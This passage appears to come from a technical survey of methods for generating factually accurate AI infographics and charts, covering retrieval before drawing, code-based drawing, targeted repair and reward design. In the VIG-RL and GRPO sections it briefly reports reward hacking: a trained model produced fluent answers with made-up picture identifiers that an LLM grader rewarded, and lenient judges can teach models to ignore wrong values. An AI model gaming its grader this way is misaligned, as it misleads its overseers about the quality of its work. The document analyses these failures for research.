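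The figures for selective search probably overstate how much searching helps. Gemini 3 Flash chose the searches, then kept the better of two pictures, one drawn with the search results and one without. Having two attempts can raise a score even if the search adds nothing, which may explain the gain on requests that needed no outside knowledge. The researchers had also picked those requests because the models did well on them, so a somewhat lower score on a second drawing would not be surprising.

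### Gen-Searcher

*Gen-Searcher* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open vision-language model, to carry out the first three steps and left the image model unchanged. The trained model can search the web for text, search for pictures, and open a page to get a summary. After each result, it either searches again or finishes with a detailed prompt and up to five reference pictures. The prompt specifies what to take from each picture, such as the coat in the first one.

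No suitable training data existed, so the researchers had other models produce it. Gemini 3 Pro wrote requests that take several searches to answer, then carried out the searches. Nano Banana Pro drew a picture from each result, and a third model, Seed1.8, scored the examples so that the researchers could remove poor ones. This left about 17,000 of the 30,000 examples. People verified 630 of them, which became a benchmark called KnowGen, and the rest became training data.

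Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate 10,000 of Gemini's searches. The second used reinforcement learning on another 6,000 requests, with the model making six attempts at each. The reward for an attempt is

*R* = (1 − α) × *R*_image + α × *R*_text, with α = 0.5.

The image reward is a grade for the finished picture. The text reward is a grade for the prompt and the choice of references, based on whether they contain enough correct information to produce the right picture. GPT-4.1 gives both grades. The training method, GRPO, then compares each attempt with the others for the same request:

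*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the six rewards) / standard deviation of the six rewards.

Attempts with a positive *A* become more likely in future, and those with a negative *A* less likely.

The text reward is there because a weak image model can spoil the results of a good search. Suppose one attempt finds the right wind-power values and another finds wrong ones, but the image model garbles both charts. The image reward might then be the same for both attempts, say 0.2. With text rewards of 1 and 0.25, the combined rewards are 0.60 and 0.225, so training favours the better search. The text reward alone could favour prompts full of correct facts that no image model can draw.

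The image reward is also the benchmark's score, called K-Score:

K-Score = 0.1 × faithfulness + 0.4 × visual correctness + 0.4 × text accuracy + 0.1 × aesthetics.

Faithfulness here means only that the requested elements are present. Visual correctness is agreement with the reference picture in features such as a face or a building's shape, and text accuracy covers any words and numbers the picture needs. Each part gets 0, 0.5 or 1, and the published scores are averages multiplied by 100. The table also shows text accuracy for the half of the benchmark devoted to science and general knowledge:

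| Image model | K-Score alone | K-Score with Gen-Searcher | Text accuracy alone | Text accuracy with Gen-Searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 15.0 | 31.5 | 0.3 | 17.2 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 31.0 | 47.3 | 26.2 | 43.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 50.4 | 53.3 | 49.3 | 49.3 |

Gen-Searcher trained only with a Qwen image model, but it improved Seedream 4.5 just as much, so what it learned carries over to other image models. For Qwen-Image, nearly all the gain came from visual correctness and text accuracy. Without search, the model had earned about 12 of its 15 points for including the requested elements and producing attractive images.

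Gen-Searcher raised Nano Banana Pro's score by only three points and did not improve its text accuracy. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model already searches for text on its own but not for reference pictures. Most of the facts in an infographic are in its text, so Gen-Searcher would have added little for someone making one with Nano Banana Pro, the best model in the test.

Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. An untrained Qwen3-VL-8B with the same kind of tools and a fixed set of instructions raised Qwen-Image's score from 15.0 to 22.9. Training the model to imitate Gemini brought the score to 28.2, and reinforcement learning added the last 3.4 points. Leaving out either reward lowered the score by about two points.

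GPT-4.1 used the same formula to grade the benchmark and the training attempts, so Gen-Searcher may partly have learned to produce pictures that GPT-4.1 scores highly. Qwen-Image's score still rose from 0.62 to 0.77 on WISE, a separate and easier test of knowledge in pictures. Another weakness is that Nano Banana Pro drew all the reference pictures. If Gemini found a wrong date for a training example and nobody noticed, attempts that repeated it would have earned a higher reward.

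### Searching in rounds

ORIG, the system Tian and colleagues used to get their web-search results, needs no training. It starts with a quick search to learn what unfamiliar names refer to, so that it doesn't plan later searches around a misunderstanding. A language model then splits the request into smaller questions and decides whether each calls for text or pictures. ORIG discards results that are irrelevant or that conflict with what it has already gathered, and searches again if the rest isn't enough. Finally, it picks out the details that can be drawn and writes the prompt.

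With GPT-Image-1, ORIG scored 50.1 using both text and pictures, compared with 45.8 using only text and 44.9 using only pictures. Text helped more with quantities, positions and the order of steps, which matter most in diagrams, while pictures helped more with appearance.

More searching did not always help. With Nano Banana, a second round of searching raised the share of needed facts that ORIG found from 70.6 to 75.0 per cent, and the accuracy of the pictures from 50.3 to 51.4. A third round found almost nothing new and lowered accuracy to 50.9. By then the prompts had grown to about 600 tokens with nearly three reference pictures each, and Tian and colleagues think the extra detail interfered with image generation.

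A rough calculation supports this. ORIG found about 75 per cent of the facts, and Nano Banana passed 82 per cent of the questions when people supplied all the evidence. If Nano Banana had used ORIG's evidence equally well, it should have passed at least 61 per cent (0.75 × 0.82), but it passed 51 per cent.

### Rewriting the evidence as a caption

Chen, Shou and colleagues (2026) examined this loss in *Unify-Agent*. They gave Bagel, an open model that can both interpret and draw pictures, 200 requests for unfamiliar characters, objects and scenes. Adding background text to the request helped, but adding two real photographs or drawings of the subject helped much more. Adding both text and pictures helped slightly less than adding pictures alone. Much of the text described things that can't be seen, and it seems to have interfered with the instructions.

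Unify-Agent rewrites its evidence before drawing. It identifies what information is missing, searches for text and then for pictures, and turns the results into a caption. The caption specifies the features that identify the subject, such as a character's hair or a building's roof, and the scene and style the user asked for. The drawing step uses only this caption and the chosen pictures, not the original search results.

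The researchers trained Bagel to do all of this on 143,000 examples of searches, captions and pictures. To test each caption, they had Nano Banana Pro draw from it and GPT-4o compare the result with a real picture of the subject. They dropped the example if five attempts failed. On their own benchmark, FactIP, the trained system scored as follows:

| Version | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Bagel without search | 50.9 |
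| Unify-Agent without picture search | 56.2 |
| Unify-Agent without the caption step | 62.9 |
| Unify-Agent without text search | 65.4 |
| Full Unify-Agent | 73.2 |

The caption step accounts for about ten points on this benchmark, but the benchmark covers characters, food, landmarks and similar subjects, where appearance matters most. In an infographic, the dates and quantities are the content. A caption for the wind-power chart would have to copy all five values exactly, because a summary such as "B has about three quarters as much as A" would leave out the numbers needed to draw it correctly.

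Reasoning in words before drawing helps a model that already has the facts or can work them out, but it can't reveal what an unfamiliar landmark looks like. On WISE, this reasoning alone raises Bagel's score from 0.52 to 0.70, while Unify-Agent and Gen-Searcher with Qwen-Image both score 0.77. On FactIP, the same reasoning lowered Bagel's score from 50.9 to 47.0.

### Changing the chart to fit the evidence

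Charts pose a different problem because the web may not have every number a planned chart needs. In the earlier example, a plan for five countries over ten years needed 50 numbers, and the system found three.

FECA, which Yue and colleagues designed for such cases, separates the purpose of a chart from its plan. The purpose, here to compare the countries' wind power, stays fixed. The plan specifies what to measure, how to arrange it, and which countries and years to include. FECA searches for the data in the plan and copies the values it finds. A language model then checks whether the values cover everything the plan needs, and accepts the plan if they do. Otherwise, it revises the plan to suit the data, perhaps to a bar chart of the three countries in that single year, and FECA searches again. FECA drops the chart if it can't find a workable plan within four rounds.

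FECA writes the plotting code only after accepting a plan, and the program takes its values directly from the evidence. If the chart fails to render or is hard to read, the system may change the code but not the data. It also rewrites the outline of the report, so that the text doesn't describe a ten-year trend when the chart covers a single year.

In the audit of research systems, FECA had 86.1 per cent of its numbers verified, compared with 63 per cent for OpenAI Deep Research, the best of the other six. Two reduced versions of FECA show what revising the plan contributes:

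| Version | Charts per report | Numbers verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One search, no revision | 3.16 | 77.7 |
| Up to four searches, plan fixed | 4.46 | 70.3 |
| Up to four searches, plan revised | 8.63 | 86.1 |

Searching more with a fixed plan produced more charts but lowered the share of verified numbers. Letting the plan change increased both. FECA accepted 24.5 per cent of its plans at the first attempt and another 54.1 per cent in later rounds, and dropped the remaining 21 per cent, approximately.

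The extra rounds raised token use by 58 per cent, from 812,000 to 1,279,000 per report. Because the number of charts nearly tripled, the number of tokens per chart fell from about 257,000 to 148,000. The second round alone doubled the number of charts, and the overall quality of the reports hardly improved after that, so two rounds may be enough for many users.

Revision works well when the system chooses which charts to put in a report. But if a user asked for ten years of data, a chart of one year may be factual without meeting the request, and the system should at least tell the user what it changed.

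### What human raters preferred

FECA's advantage over OpenAI's system was smaller among human raters than in the audit. On numerical fidelity, the raters preferred FECA's report for 35 per cent of 20 topics and OpenAI's for 25 per cent, and called the other 40 per cent a tie. That is a difference of two topics, which could easily be chance. They preferred FECA to TVIR by a much clearer 75 to 15 per cent.

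The raters may have missed errors, but they may also have judged how many dubious numbers a report contained rather than what share of its numbers were dubious. A FECA report averages 8.6 charts with about 21 numbers in each, while an OpenAI report averages 2.7 charts with about four in each. Of the numbers in a FECA report, 14 per cent are unverified, which is about 25 numbers, compared with about four in an OpenAI report. A rater could therefore reasonably find more dubious numbers in the FECA report, even though any single number in it is more likely to be right.

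The audit starts from the evidence supplied with each chart, which also suits FECA's design because FECA does not draw a chart without evidence. This requirement helps readers trace a number, but it doesn't show that the source was right.

### Using an existing picture

A system can avoid errors in drawing by showing an existing picture instead. Yu, Guang and colleagues (2026), in *VIG-RL*, trained a model to answer questions with text and retrieved pictures, and barred it from generating any. In their example, an image model drew the Giant Wild Goose Pagoda in China with the wrong number of storeys and the wrong colour railings. VIG-RL would insert a photograph of the pagoda.

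Each picture the search returns has an identifier. The model writes that identifier where the picture should go, and ordinary software replaces it with the original file, so no pixel changes. The search compares the query with the text around each picture, because the meaning of a scientific figure often depends on its caption. On questions about scientific papers, matching the query to the pictures themselves instead lowered the F1 score for choosing the right pictures from 84 to 51.

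The reward for training is

*R* = format × (text quality + precision of inserted pictures + recall of the search).

The format term is 1 if the model used its tools correctly and 0 otherwise. A language model grades the text, and fixed rules compare the pictures with a list of correct ones. Yu and colleagues also tried having a language model do all the grading. The text score then reached 80.5, but the F1 for pictures fell to 0, because the model being trained had learned to write fluent answers with made-up identifiers, which the grading model rewarded.

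With the full reward, an 8-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 for pictures of 78.9 over six sets of questions, compared with 57.7 for the same model given all the search results at once. A broader score for the whole answer rose from 56.4 to 78.1. Results were much weaker for manuals and recipes, with F1 scores of 44 and 55. Both need several pictures in the right order, and neither was in the training data.

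This method works only if a suitable picture exists. An archive may have a good photograph of a pagoda but no chart of exactly these five countries in 2025. "Verified" in the paper's title means only that the picture comes from a retrieved document. A published chart may be out of date or have a misleading axis, and VIG-RL would reproduce those flaws.

### Wrong sources and wrong drawings

Searching can replace a number the model invented with an error from a source. If a page lists C's target for 2030 as its current wind power, a system may copy 45 into the specification, draw it correctly and cite the page. The citation makes the error easier to trace but also makes the chart more convincing. Comparing several sources helps if they are independent, but many websites copy figures from one another. Yue and colleagues warn that FECA's sources may be outdated, incomplete or biased, and that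 the language model comparing them with the plan can also make mistakes.

An image model can still draw a picture wrongly when it has the correct evidence. When people supplied the evidence for ORIG's requests, the three image models still failed 18 to 26 per cent of the questions. Some of these failures may be mistakes by the judge, but Feng and colleagues show a clear case in which Qwen-Image drew several characters wrongly even though Gen-Searcher had found the right information about them.

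*Agentic Visual Generation* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that plan and control image models, classifies retrieval before drawing as control over the model's input. A system that controls only the input can't respond to errors in the finished picture.

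## Choosing how to draw the graphic and repairing its errors

A system that has found the right values still has to choose how to draw them. Suppose it has confirmed the wind-power figures for countries A to E and has to put them on a poster with a turbine in the background. An image model could produce the whole poster, a program could draw all of it, or an image model could produce the turbine and a program could place the chart and text over it.

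### Pixels, code or a mixture

An image model draws an attractive turbine in a consistent style in one step, but it can get any of the values wrong. Correcting one label can also damage other parts of the picture, because the model may redraw them too.

Diagrams drawn with code have accurate lettering but often look dull. *CAGE* (2026) tested this approach on 400 requests for school diagrams. Programs written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet printed 96 per cent of the labels exactly right, because ordinary fonts supply the letters, but the diagrams' visual rating was only 2.1 out of 5. A commercial image model drew a better-looking diagram of photosynthesis but misspelled "stomata" as "Stomaata". Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may design better diagrams. Even with exact lettering, a program can attach a label to the wrong part.

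A hybrid approach uses code for text, numbers and charts and an image model for the illustration. Errors are most likely where the two are combined. For example, code can end an arrow at exact coordinates, but the position of a turbine's gearbox must first be found in the generated illustration. The image model may also add stray lettering in the space reserved for the chart.

In *PaperBanana*, Zhu, Meng and colleagues (2026) present a system for illustrating research papers. It uses an image model for diagrams of methods and Python for statistical plots. When they tried the image model on plots, the results looked better, but dense plots contained made-up numbers. They suggest combining the two approaches.

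### Python or HTML

A system that draws with code also has to choose a language. Tang, Dong and colleagues tested this for DeepChart by giving each model the same source and calculated values and asking it to draw the chart in Python or as a web page in HTML. Because a missing picture has a visual score of 0, the last two columns divide this score by the share of programs that produced a picture:

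| Model | Produced a picture (%): Python | HTML | Visual score: Python | HTML | Score per picture: Python | HTML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.5 | 98.3 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.4 | 93.1 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.5 | 85.4 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The two proprietary models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, got higher visual scores with HTML than with Python, but only because more of their HTML programs produced a picture. Among the charts that did appear, those drawn in Python scored higher for all four models. The charts that appeared only in HTML may have been harder to draw, which would lower HTML's score per picture. A web page can also yield a screenshot when its script has failed, so some HTML pictures may be incomplete.

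When eight models could choose the language, they chose Python in 1,591 of 1,600 trials. Tang, Dong and colleagues consider this a poor choice for the proprietary models. It looks more sensible if the system can rerun a program that crashes, because that reduces Python's main disadvantage. The test doesn't measure which language is better for plotting values accurately, because the visual score is based on questions that don't involve exact numbers.

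### From a document to a description to code

In *Infogen* (Ghosh, Garimella and colleagues, 2025), a language model first turns the document into a structured description that lists each chart's type, axes, data and position. A second model writes Python code from this description, and a third reviews the code and suggests corrections, for up to five rounds.

To produce the description, the researchers trained three language models on examples from a collection of 3,463 infographics by the Pew Research Center. A fourth model picks the best of the three descriptions. The table compares the result with GPT-4o, which received 20 selected examples in its prompt:

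| Measure | GPT-4o (%) | Infogen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of charts | 57.7 | 74.7 |
| Type of each chart | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| Statistics extracted correctly | 88.6 | 89.6 |

Infogen was much better at deciding how many charts to draw but hardly better at getting the numbers right. A reviewer who compares the code only with the description can't find wrong numbers in the description itself.

The task was also easier than working from a real report, because GPT-4o had written the input texts from the finished infographics and they averaged only 185 words. Human raters gave Infogen's graphics 4.1 out of 5 for accurate data and well-aligned charts, compared with 2.4 for a GPT-4o version. This rating combines two qualities, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more accurate data.

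### Changing one thing and everything that depends on it

Correcting one part of a graphic often requires changing other parts. Suppose a dashboard shows readings of 42, 74, 86 and 95, with a warning for every reading above 80 and a total of two warnings. If a user raises the threshold to 90, the reading of 86 must lose its warning and the total must fall to one. The readings must stay the same.

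This example comes from Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels or Code?*, who tested ten systems on 1,573 edits to charts, diagrams, web pages and documents. Every system received only a picture and an instruction, so those that use code first had to reconstruct the picture as a program. The table gives the percentage of required points that four of them satisfied:

| System | Drawing method | Requested change | Dependent changes | Rest preserved | Average time (seconds) |
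|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | Pixels | 73.0 | 52.7 | 91.6 | 154 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | Pixels | 75.6 | 62.2 | 89.0 | 227 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Code | 80.6 | 66.4 | 92.5 | 300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | Code, with tools | 82.5 | 69.8 | 95.7 | 810 |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let the model look at its drawing and revise it. Code did better on dependent changes, but its lead over Seedream was small. Seedream failed to finish 6 per cent of the tasks. On the tasks that each system finished, Seedream scored 66.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.3. GPT Image 2 was the fastest and had the highest rating for appearance.

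Telling the models which dependent changes to make helped far more than switching from pixels to code. On a subset of 316 tasks, these instructions raised GPT Image 2's score for dependent changes from 55.1 to 86.8. The score for DeepSeek-Flash, which writes code, rose from 65.2 to 88.6. Giving DeepSeek-Flash the picture's original source code raised this score only to 69.6, but its score for preserving the rest of the picture rose from 84.2 to 95.9. The instructions came from the plans behind the reference pictures, so they largely told the models what the judge would look for. Still, a repair system should work out what depends on a change before it edits anything.

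Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *InfoEdit*, compared pixel editing with code editing on 4,000 changes to infographics, and gave the code editor the source file as well as the picture. An edit succeeded only if it made the requested change and kept all the other content intact:

| Edit | GPT Image 2, pixels (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen a text | 85.9 | 68.5 |
| Insert an element | 72.0 | 71.0 |
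| Swap two blocks | 25.5 | 60.2 |
| Change the shape of the canvas | 64.4 | 46.8 |
| Average | 62.0 | 61.6 |

Code was much better at swapping blocks, which are separate objects in the source file. The image model did better when everything had to fit into a new space. Both can damage parts of the graphic outside the requested change. GPT Image 2 lengthened the text as requested in 99 per cent of cases but damaged something else in 13 per cent, such as by covering a neighbouring element. A checker that looked only at the requested change would miss this damage.

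To correct a diagram, PaperBanana uses a critic model to compare it with the source text and rewrite the description, and the image model then redraws the whole diagram from the new description. In the published scores, 50 means a diagram is as good as the one the original researchers made. A step meant to improve the style lowered faithfulness from 39 to 31, and three rounds of criticism then raised it to 46. But Gemini 3 Pro both criticized and scored the diagrams, so some of the recovery may reflect that model's biases.

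### A graph that links each element to its evidence

InfoAgent, the system by Li and colleagues that combines an image model with code, tries to avoid redrawing the parts that are already right. It first collects evidence and divides it into short passages. Then a language model plans the infographic as a graph, in which each element has its own record. Suppose the poster now includes a pie chart, in which C has 20 per cent of the five countries' wind power. The record for the callout beside C's slice might contain the following:

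| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type and priority | Value, critical |
| Content | "20%" |
| Evidence | The passage in a report that gives C's share |
| Place | Right of the pie chart |
| Drawing method | Code for the text and arrow |
| Connections | Points to C's slice |
| Checks | Exact text, support from the evidence, arrow ends inside C's slice, nothing overlaps |

If a factual element has no supporting passage, InfoAgent leaves it out. The connections between records show which other elements a change could affect.

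InfoAgent has three drawing layers. An image model produces backgrounds and illustrations, code draws exact text and charts as editable SVG objects, and a third layer, also in SVG, adds arrows, callouts and other connections. The system assigns each element to the smallest combination of layers that can draw it. It also records which object or area in the finished picture belongs to each element, so it can find the element again when a check fails.

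Each check returns pass, fail or unknown, along with a reason. A program can read the exact wording and position of an SVG object. For an object inside the illustration, such as the turbine's gearbox, a vision model has to find it first. If the model's confidence is too low, the check returns unknown, and InfoAgent doesn't count a critical unknown as a pass.

### An arrow that points to the wrong slice

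Suppose the callout correctly reads "20%", but its arrow points to B's slice, which is 26 per cent of the pie. A text-recognition program would find nothing wrong. InfoAgent's check on the arrow fails, and the graph identifies the callout and C's slice as the elements to look at. The system could now try two repairs:

| Critical check | Before | Move the whole callout | Move only the arrow's tip |
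|---|---|---|---|
| Callout reads "20%" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Evidence supports 20 per cent | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Arrow ends inside C's slice | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| D's label is fully visible | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Source note is fully visible | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Moving the callout fixes the arrow but covers D's label, so InfoAgent rejects that repair and accepts the other. It accepts a repair only if all three conditions hold:

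- The number of critical checks that fail or return unknown goes down.
- Every critical check that passed before still passes.
- Every other check that passed before, and concerns only elements outside the affected part of the graph, still passes.

An affected element can therefore do worse on a non-critical check. For example, the callout might end up slightly out of line with its neighbours.

InfoAgent tries the smallest repairs first. It starts with a single field of one record, then moves to the whole element, the elements connected to it, and the surrounding region. It redraws everything only if none of these repairs works. In one published example, a film's box-office figure needed more room, so the system reduced the type from 34 to 31 pixels, left the number unchanged and repeated the relevant checks. InfoAgent allows up to three rounds of repairs and reports any critical check it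 couldn't resolve.

### How much the mixture and the repairs help

Li and colleagues ran InfoAgent and several alternatives on all 600 requests in IGenBench, which grades infographics with yes/no questions:

| Method | Question-level accuracy | Graphic-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image alone | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-Image with InfoAgent's plan as its prompt | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Code only | 0.82 | 0.32 |
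| InfoAgent before repair | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| InfoAgent after repair | 0.93 | 0.59 |

The plan alone made little difference to Qwen-Image, so most of InfoAgent's gain comes from drawing with code and then making repairs. But Qwen-Image is a weak baseline. Nano Banana Pro scored 0.49 in January without code or repairs, higher than InfoAgent's score before repairs.

Even the ten-point lead after repair is uncertain, because Li and colleagues took Nano Banana Pro's result from the January study. Qwen-Image's question-level accuracy was 0.36 in that study and 0.43 in theirs. The difference could come from more lenient grading, which would have raised InfoAgent's score but not Nano Banana Pro's, or from a newer version of Qwen-Image.

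The gains were much smaller on the researchers' own benchmark, where each of 200 test requests comes with a fixed set of evidence. A graphic passes only if it meets every requirement on its checklist and has no other critical error:

| Method | Graphics that passed (%) | Image quality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image alone, without evidence | 17.5 | 4.51 |
| Qwen-Image with InfoAgent's plan as its prompt | 21.5 | 4.52 |
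| Code only | 23.0 | 3.92 |
| InfoAgent before repair | 23.5 | 4.50 |
| InfoAgent after repair | 28.5 | 4.62 |

InfoAgent's 28.5 per cent amounts to 57 graphics, 14 more than Qwen-Image produced from the same plan. Ten of those extra 14 came from repairs. The mixture also avoided the loss of image quality that came with using only code.

Code probably helped less here because the requests depend less on exact data. Each requires only 2.3 numbers or source notes on average, and many of the other requirements are for explanations, such as how the gut and brain communicate. Meeting every requirement is also hard because each graphic has 8.4 on average, and InfoAgent met 84 per cent of them.

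Repairs raised the average cost per graphic from 10 to 17 cents and the time from 38 to 72 seconds. Each additional graphic that passed cost about $1.30, which is cheap compared with having a person correct it.

### Small repairs do less damage

Li and colleagues also examined 120 graphics that needed repair, comparing InfoAgent's method with two alternatives:

| Repair method | Critical errors fixed (%) | Graphics with a new critical error (%) | Unrelated checks that stopped passing (%) | Area changed (%) |
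|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoAgent | 77.8 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 12.4 |
| Ignoring connected elements | 71.7 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| Redrawing everything | 67.8 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 67.3 |

Redrawing the whole graphic changed more than five times as much of the picture as InfoAgent's repairs did, but it fixed fewer errors and caused more new ones. Repairs that ignored the connections between elements changed even less of the picture, 7.8 per cent, but more than doubled the share of graphics with a new error.

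InfoAgent's checks found 90.6 per cent of the critical errors, and its repairs fixed 85.9 per cent of those, so it fixed 77.8 per cent overall, as the table shows. Better repairs alone could not raise this above 90.6 per cent, because the checks missed the remaining errors.

### What "certified" means

In InfoAgent, a graphic is "certified" when every critical check in its plan passes. A certified graphic can still contain errors, because a check can miss one or the plan may lack a necessary check. If the plan leaves out country E, for instance, no check will cover E. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate covers only the declared checks and doesn't guarantee that the facts are true.

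InfoAgent certified 115 of the 200 test graphics. A separate evaluation found critical errors in nine of the certified graphics (8 per cent), compared with 38.5 per cent of all 200. Publishing only certified graphics would therefore exclude most of those with critical errors, but also 17 without any. Only 57 of the 200 passed the full checklist, so at least 58 of the certified graphics, about half, failed it, although often on less important points.

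InfoAgent rejects any repair that makes an unrelated check fail, but it accepted some harmful repairs because its own checks missed the damage. The audit found seven such failures among 875 unrelated checks that had passed before the repairs. Checks that read SVG objects were the most reliable, with an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.85 for checks of arrows and other connections and 0.83 for checks of the content of illustrations.

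The evaluation isn't fully independent either. Different instances of Gemini planned the graphics, carried out the model-based checks and graded the results, so they may miss the same errors. The human ratings offer some reassurance, since raters preferred InfoAgent's graphic to the best competing one on 50 of 80 requests and the competitor's on 16, with 14 ties.

A certificate's reliability also depends on the evidence, because InfoAgent can certify a number it copied correctly from a wrong source. When Li and colleagues added outdated or mismatched sources to the evidence for 80 requests, the share of graphics that passed the full checklist fell from 30 to 20 per cent. With so few requests, the size of that fall is uncertain. Tang and colleagues concluded in January that infographics from image models still need human checking and editing. A person checking a certified graphic can start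 with the sources and anything the plan left out.

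## Training models to draw what is true

Correcting a graphic doesn't change the model that drew it, so the model may make the same mistake again. Training does change the model, and the checks that find errors can also supply the signal it learns from. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate correct results for example requests. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training adjusts it to raise their score, called the reward. Developers often start with supervised training and then add reinforcement learning.

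### Exact pairs from drawing code

Supervised training needs many correct examples. In *Factuality Matters*, Zhuo, Han and colleagues (2025) produced them from code. They collected about two million programs that draw charts, tables, networks, puzzles, and mathematical and scientific figures, and kept those that ran. GPT-5 described each picture and wrote two matching instructions, one for editing the picture and one for editing the program. For the wind-power chart, these might be "lower C's bar to 45" and "change the third value from 54 to 45". GPT-5 then changed the program, and running the new version produced the edited picture. After filtering, 1.3 million examples remained.

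The two pictures in a pair differ only where their programs differ, which is hard to guarantee when an image model makes the edit. If GPT-5 changed the wrong value in the program, though, the picture would match the program but not the instruction.

The researchers connected Qwen-VL, a vision-language model, to FLUX.1 Kontext, an open image model, and trained the combination in three stages. First they trained only the small network that links the two. Then they trained the image model as well, on a mixture of structured and ordinary pictures, giving less weight to backgrounds and unchanged areas. In the third stage they replaced the short instructions with GPT-5's detailed reasoning about each picture. When the finished system gets a new request, GPT-5 analyses it first.

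To test the system, they built StructBench, which has 1,714 items and about 70,000 questions. The questions are open, such as "What is the value for C?", because a model could get half of yes/no questions right by guessing. GPT-5 answers each question from the generated picture and compares its answer with the correct one. Even the correct pictures scored only about 80 per cent on the first version of the questions. Splitting compound questions and rewriting unclear ones raised this to over 95 per cent. For edits, questions about the requested change make up 90 per cent of the score, since a model could otherwise do well by returning the picture unchanged. *Beyond Plausibility* (2026) avoids model-written answers and scores edited pictures with fixed rules, using their source files.

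These are StructBench scores before and after training, in per cent:

| Task | FLUX.1 Kontext | Trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Generation, all pictures | 20.4 | 28.8 |
| Generation, charts only | 17.2 | 20.9 |
| Editing, all pictures | 37.6 | 56.0 |
| Converting a chart to another type | 24.7 | 50.8 |
| Changing a chart's colours | 44.6 | 64.1 |
| Changing a chart's numbers | 29.2 | 33.5 |

The system became much better at changing colours and chart types but gained only four points on numbers, which matter most for accuracy. It improved by about the same amount at drawing a new chart from a description.

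Training may not account for all of these gains, because the original model didn't have GPT-5's help with each request. With the same kind of help, Bagel's editing score rose from 28.9 to 38.4 without any training. GPT-5 also graded the results. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B graded them instead, the gain in editing shrank from 18 points to 12. Zhuo and colleagues write that even the best model reaches only about half accuracy, but their tables show Nano Banana 2.0 scoring 92 for generation and 67 for editing.

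### Scoring attempts against one another

When a model learns by imitating correct pictures, a wrong bar may count as only a minor error because it affects so few pixels. Reinforcement learning can reward the right height directly. The usual method is GRPO, which was also used to train Gen-Searcher to search. GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same prompt. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

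Suppose an image model draws the wind-power chart four times, and the reward is the share of the seven yes/no questions that each version passes. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.156. The last column shows what happens if the judge answers yes to the question about bar lengths every time:

| Version | Faults | Questions passed | Advantage | Advantage if the judge always passes the bars |
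|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E missing, C's bar too tall, D's label wrong | 4/7 | −1.15 | −0.90 |
| 2 | C's bar too tall, D's label wrong | 5/7 | −0.23 | +0.30 |
| 3 | D's label wrong, title misspelt | 5/7 | −0.23 | −0.90 |
| 4 | None | 7/7 | +1.61 | +1.51 |

Training with a careful judge discourages version 2. Training with the lenient judge encourages version 2, despite its wrong bar, and strongly discourages version 3, in which every bar is right. Over many requests, the model would learn to get titles and labels right and ignore bar lengths. This is a realistic worry because the judge in IGenBench disagreed with people most often on this type of question.

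Leniency does no harm if it affects all the attempts equally, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. For the same reason, a model learns nothing from a fault that all its attempts share. If all four versions had an invented source note, a question about sources would lower all four rewards by the same amount, and training would not discourage the model from inventing sources.

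Each picture gets a single advantage, which doesn't identify the part that was wrong. The model can learn this only over many attempts, because pictures with correct labels tend to score higher than similar pictures without them.

### Rewards for legible text

The simplest reward for text comes from a text-recognition program:

reward = 1 − edit distance / length of the requested text.

But a recogniser may correct a malformed letter just as it may correct a misspelling, and the picture then gets full marks.

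*TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well existing models notice malformed characters in generated pictures. On English text, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.17 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.11, while three specialised recognition programs scored 0. The researchers then trained their own recogniser on 1.4 million examples. People had marked the malformed characters in some of these, and in others a program had deleted, swapped or added strokes in Chinese characters. The version they used for the reward had an F1 of 0.86 on English text. These scores depend on roughly how many malformed characters a model reports, not on whether it identifies the right ones.

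The new reward has two equal parts:

*R* = 0.5 × wording + 0.5 × quality,

quality = max(0, 1 − 5 × malformed characters / all characters).

To score the wording, a program pairs the printed words with the requested ones and adds up their normalised edit distances, counting each missing or extra word as a full error. It divides the total by the number of words in the longer list and subtracts the result from 1. The factor of 5 in the quality formula increases the effect of rare faults. One malformed character in 50 lowers the quality score to 0.90, and ten in 50 lower it to 0.

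Zhu and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with several versions of the reward:

| Reward used in training | Wording | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary recogniser | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary recogniser, words paired | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| New recogniser, words paired | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| New recogniser, words paired, with quality score | 0.72 | 0.99 |

FLUX.1-dev did not learn to exploit the ordinary recogniser's weakness by producing malformed letters that it would accept, and most of the improvement in quality came from this simpler reward. The new recogniser helped more with the wording. It also graded the results, which could favour the model trained with it, but a separate benchmark, OneIG-Bench, shows a similar pattern. FLUX.1-dev's text score on that benchmark rose from 0.57 to 0.75 with the ordinary reward and to 0.85 with the new one.

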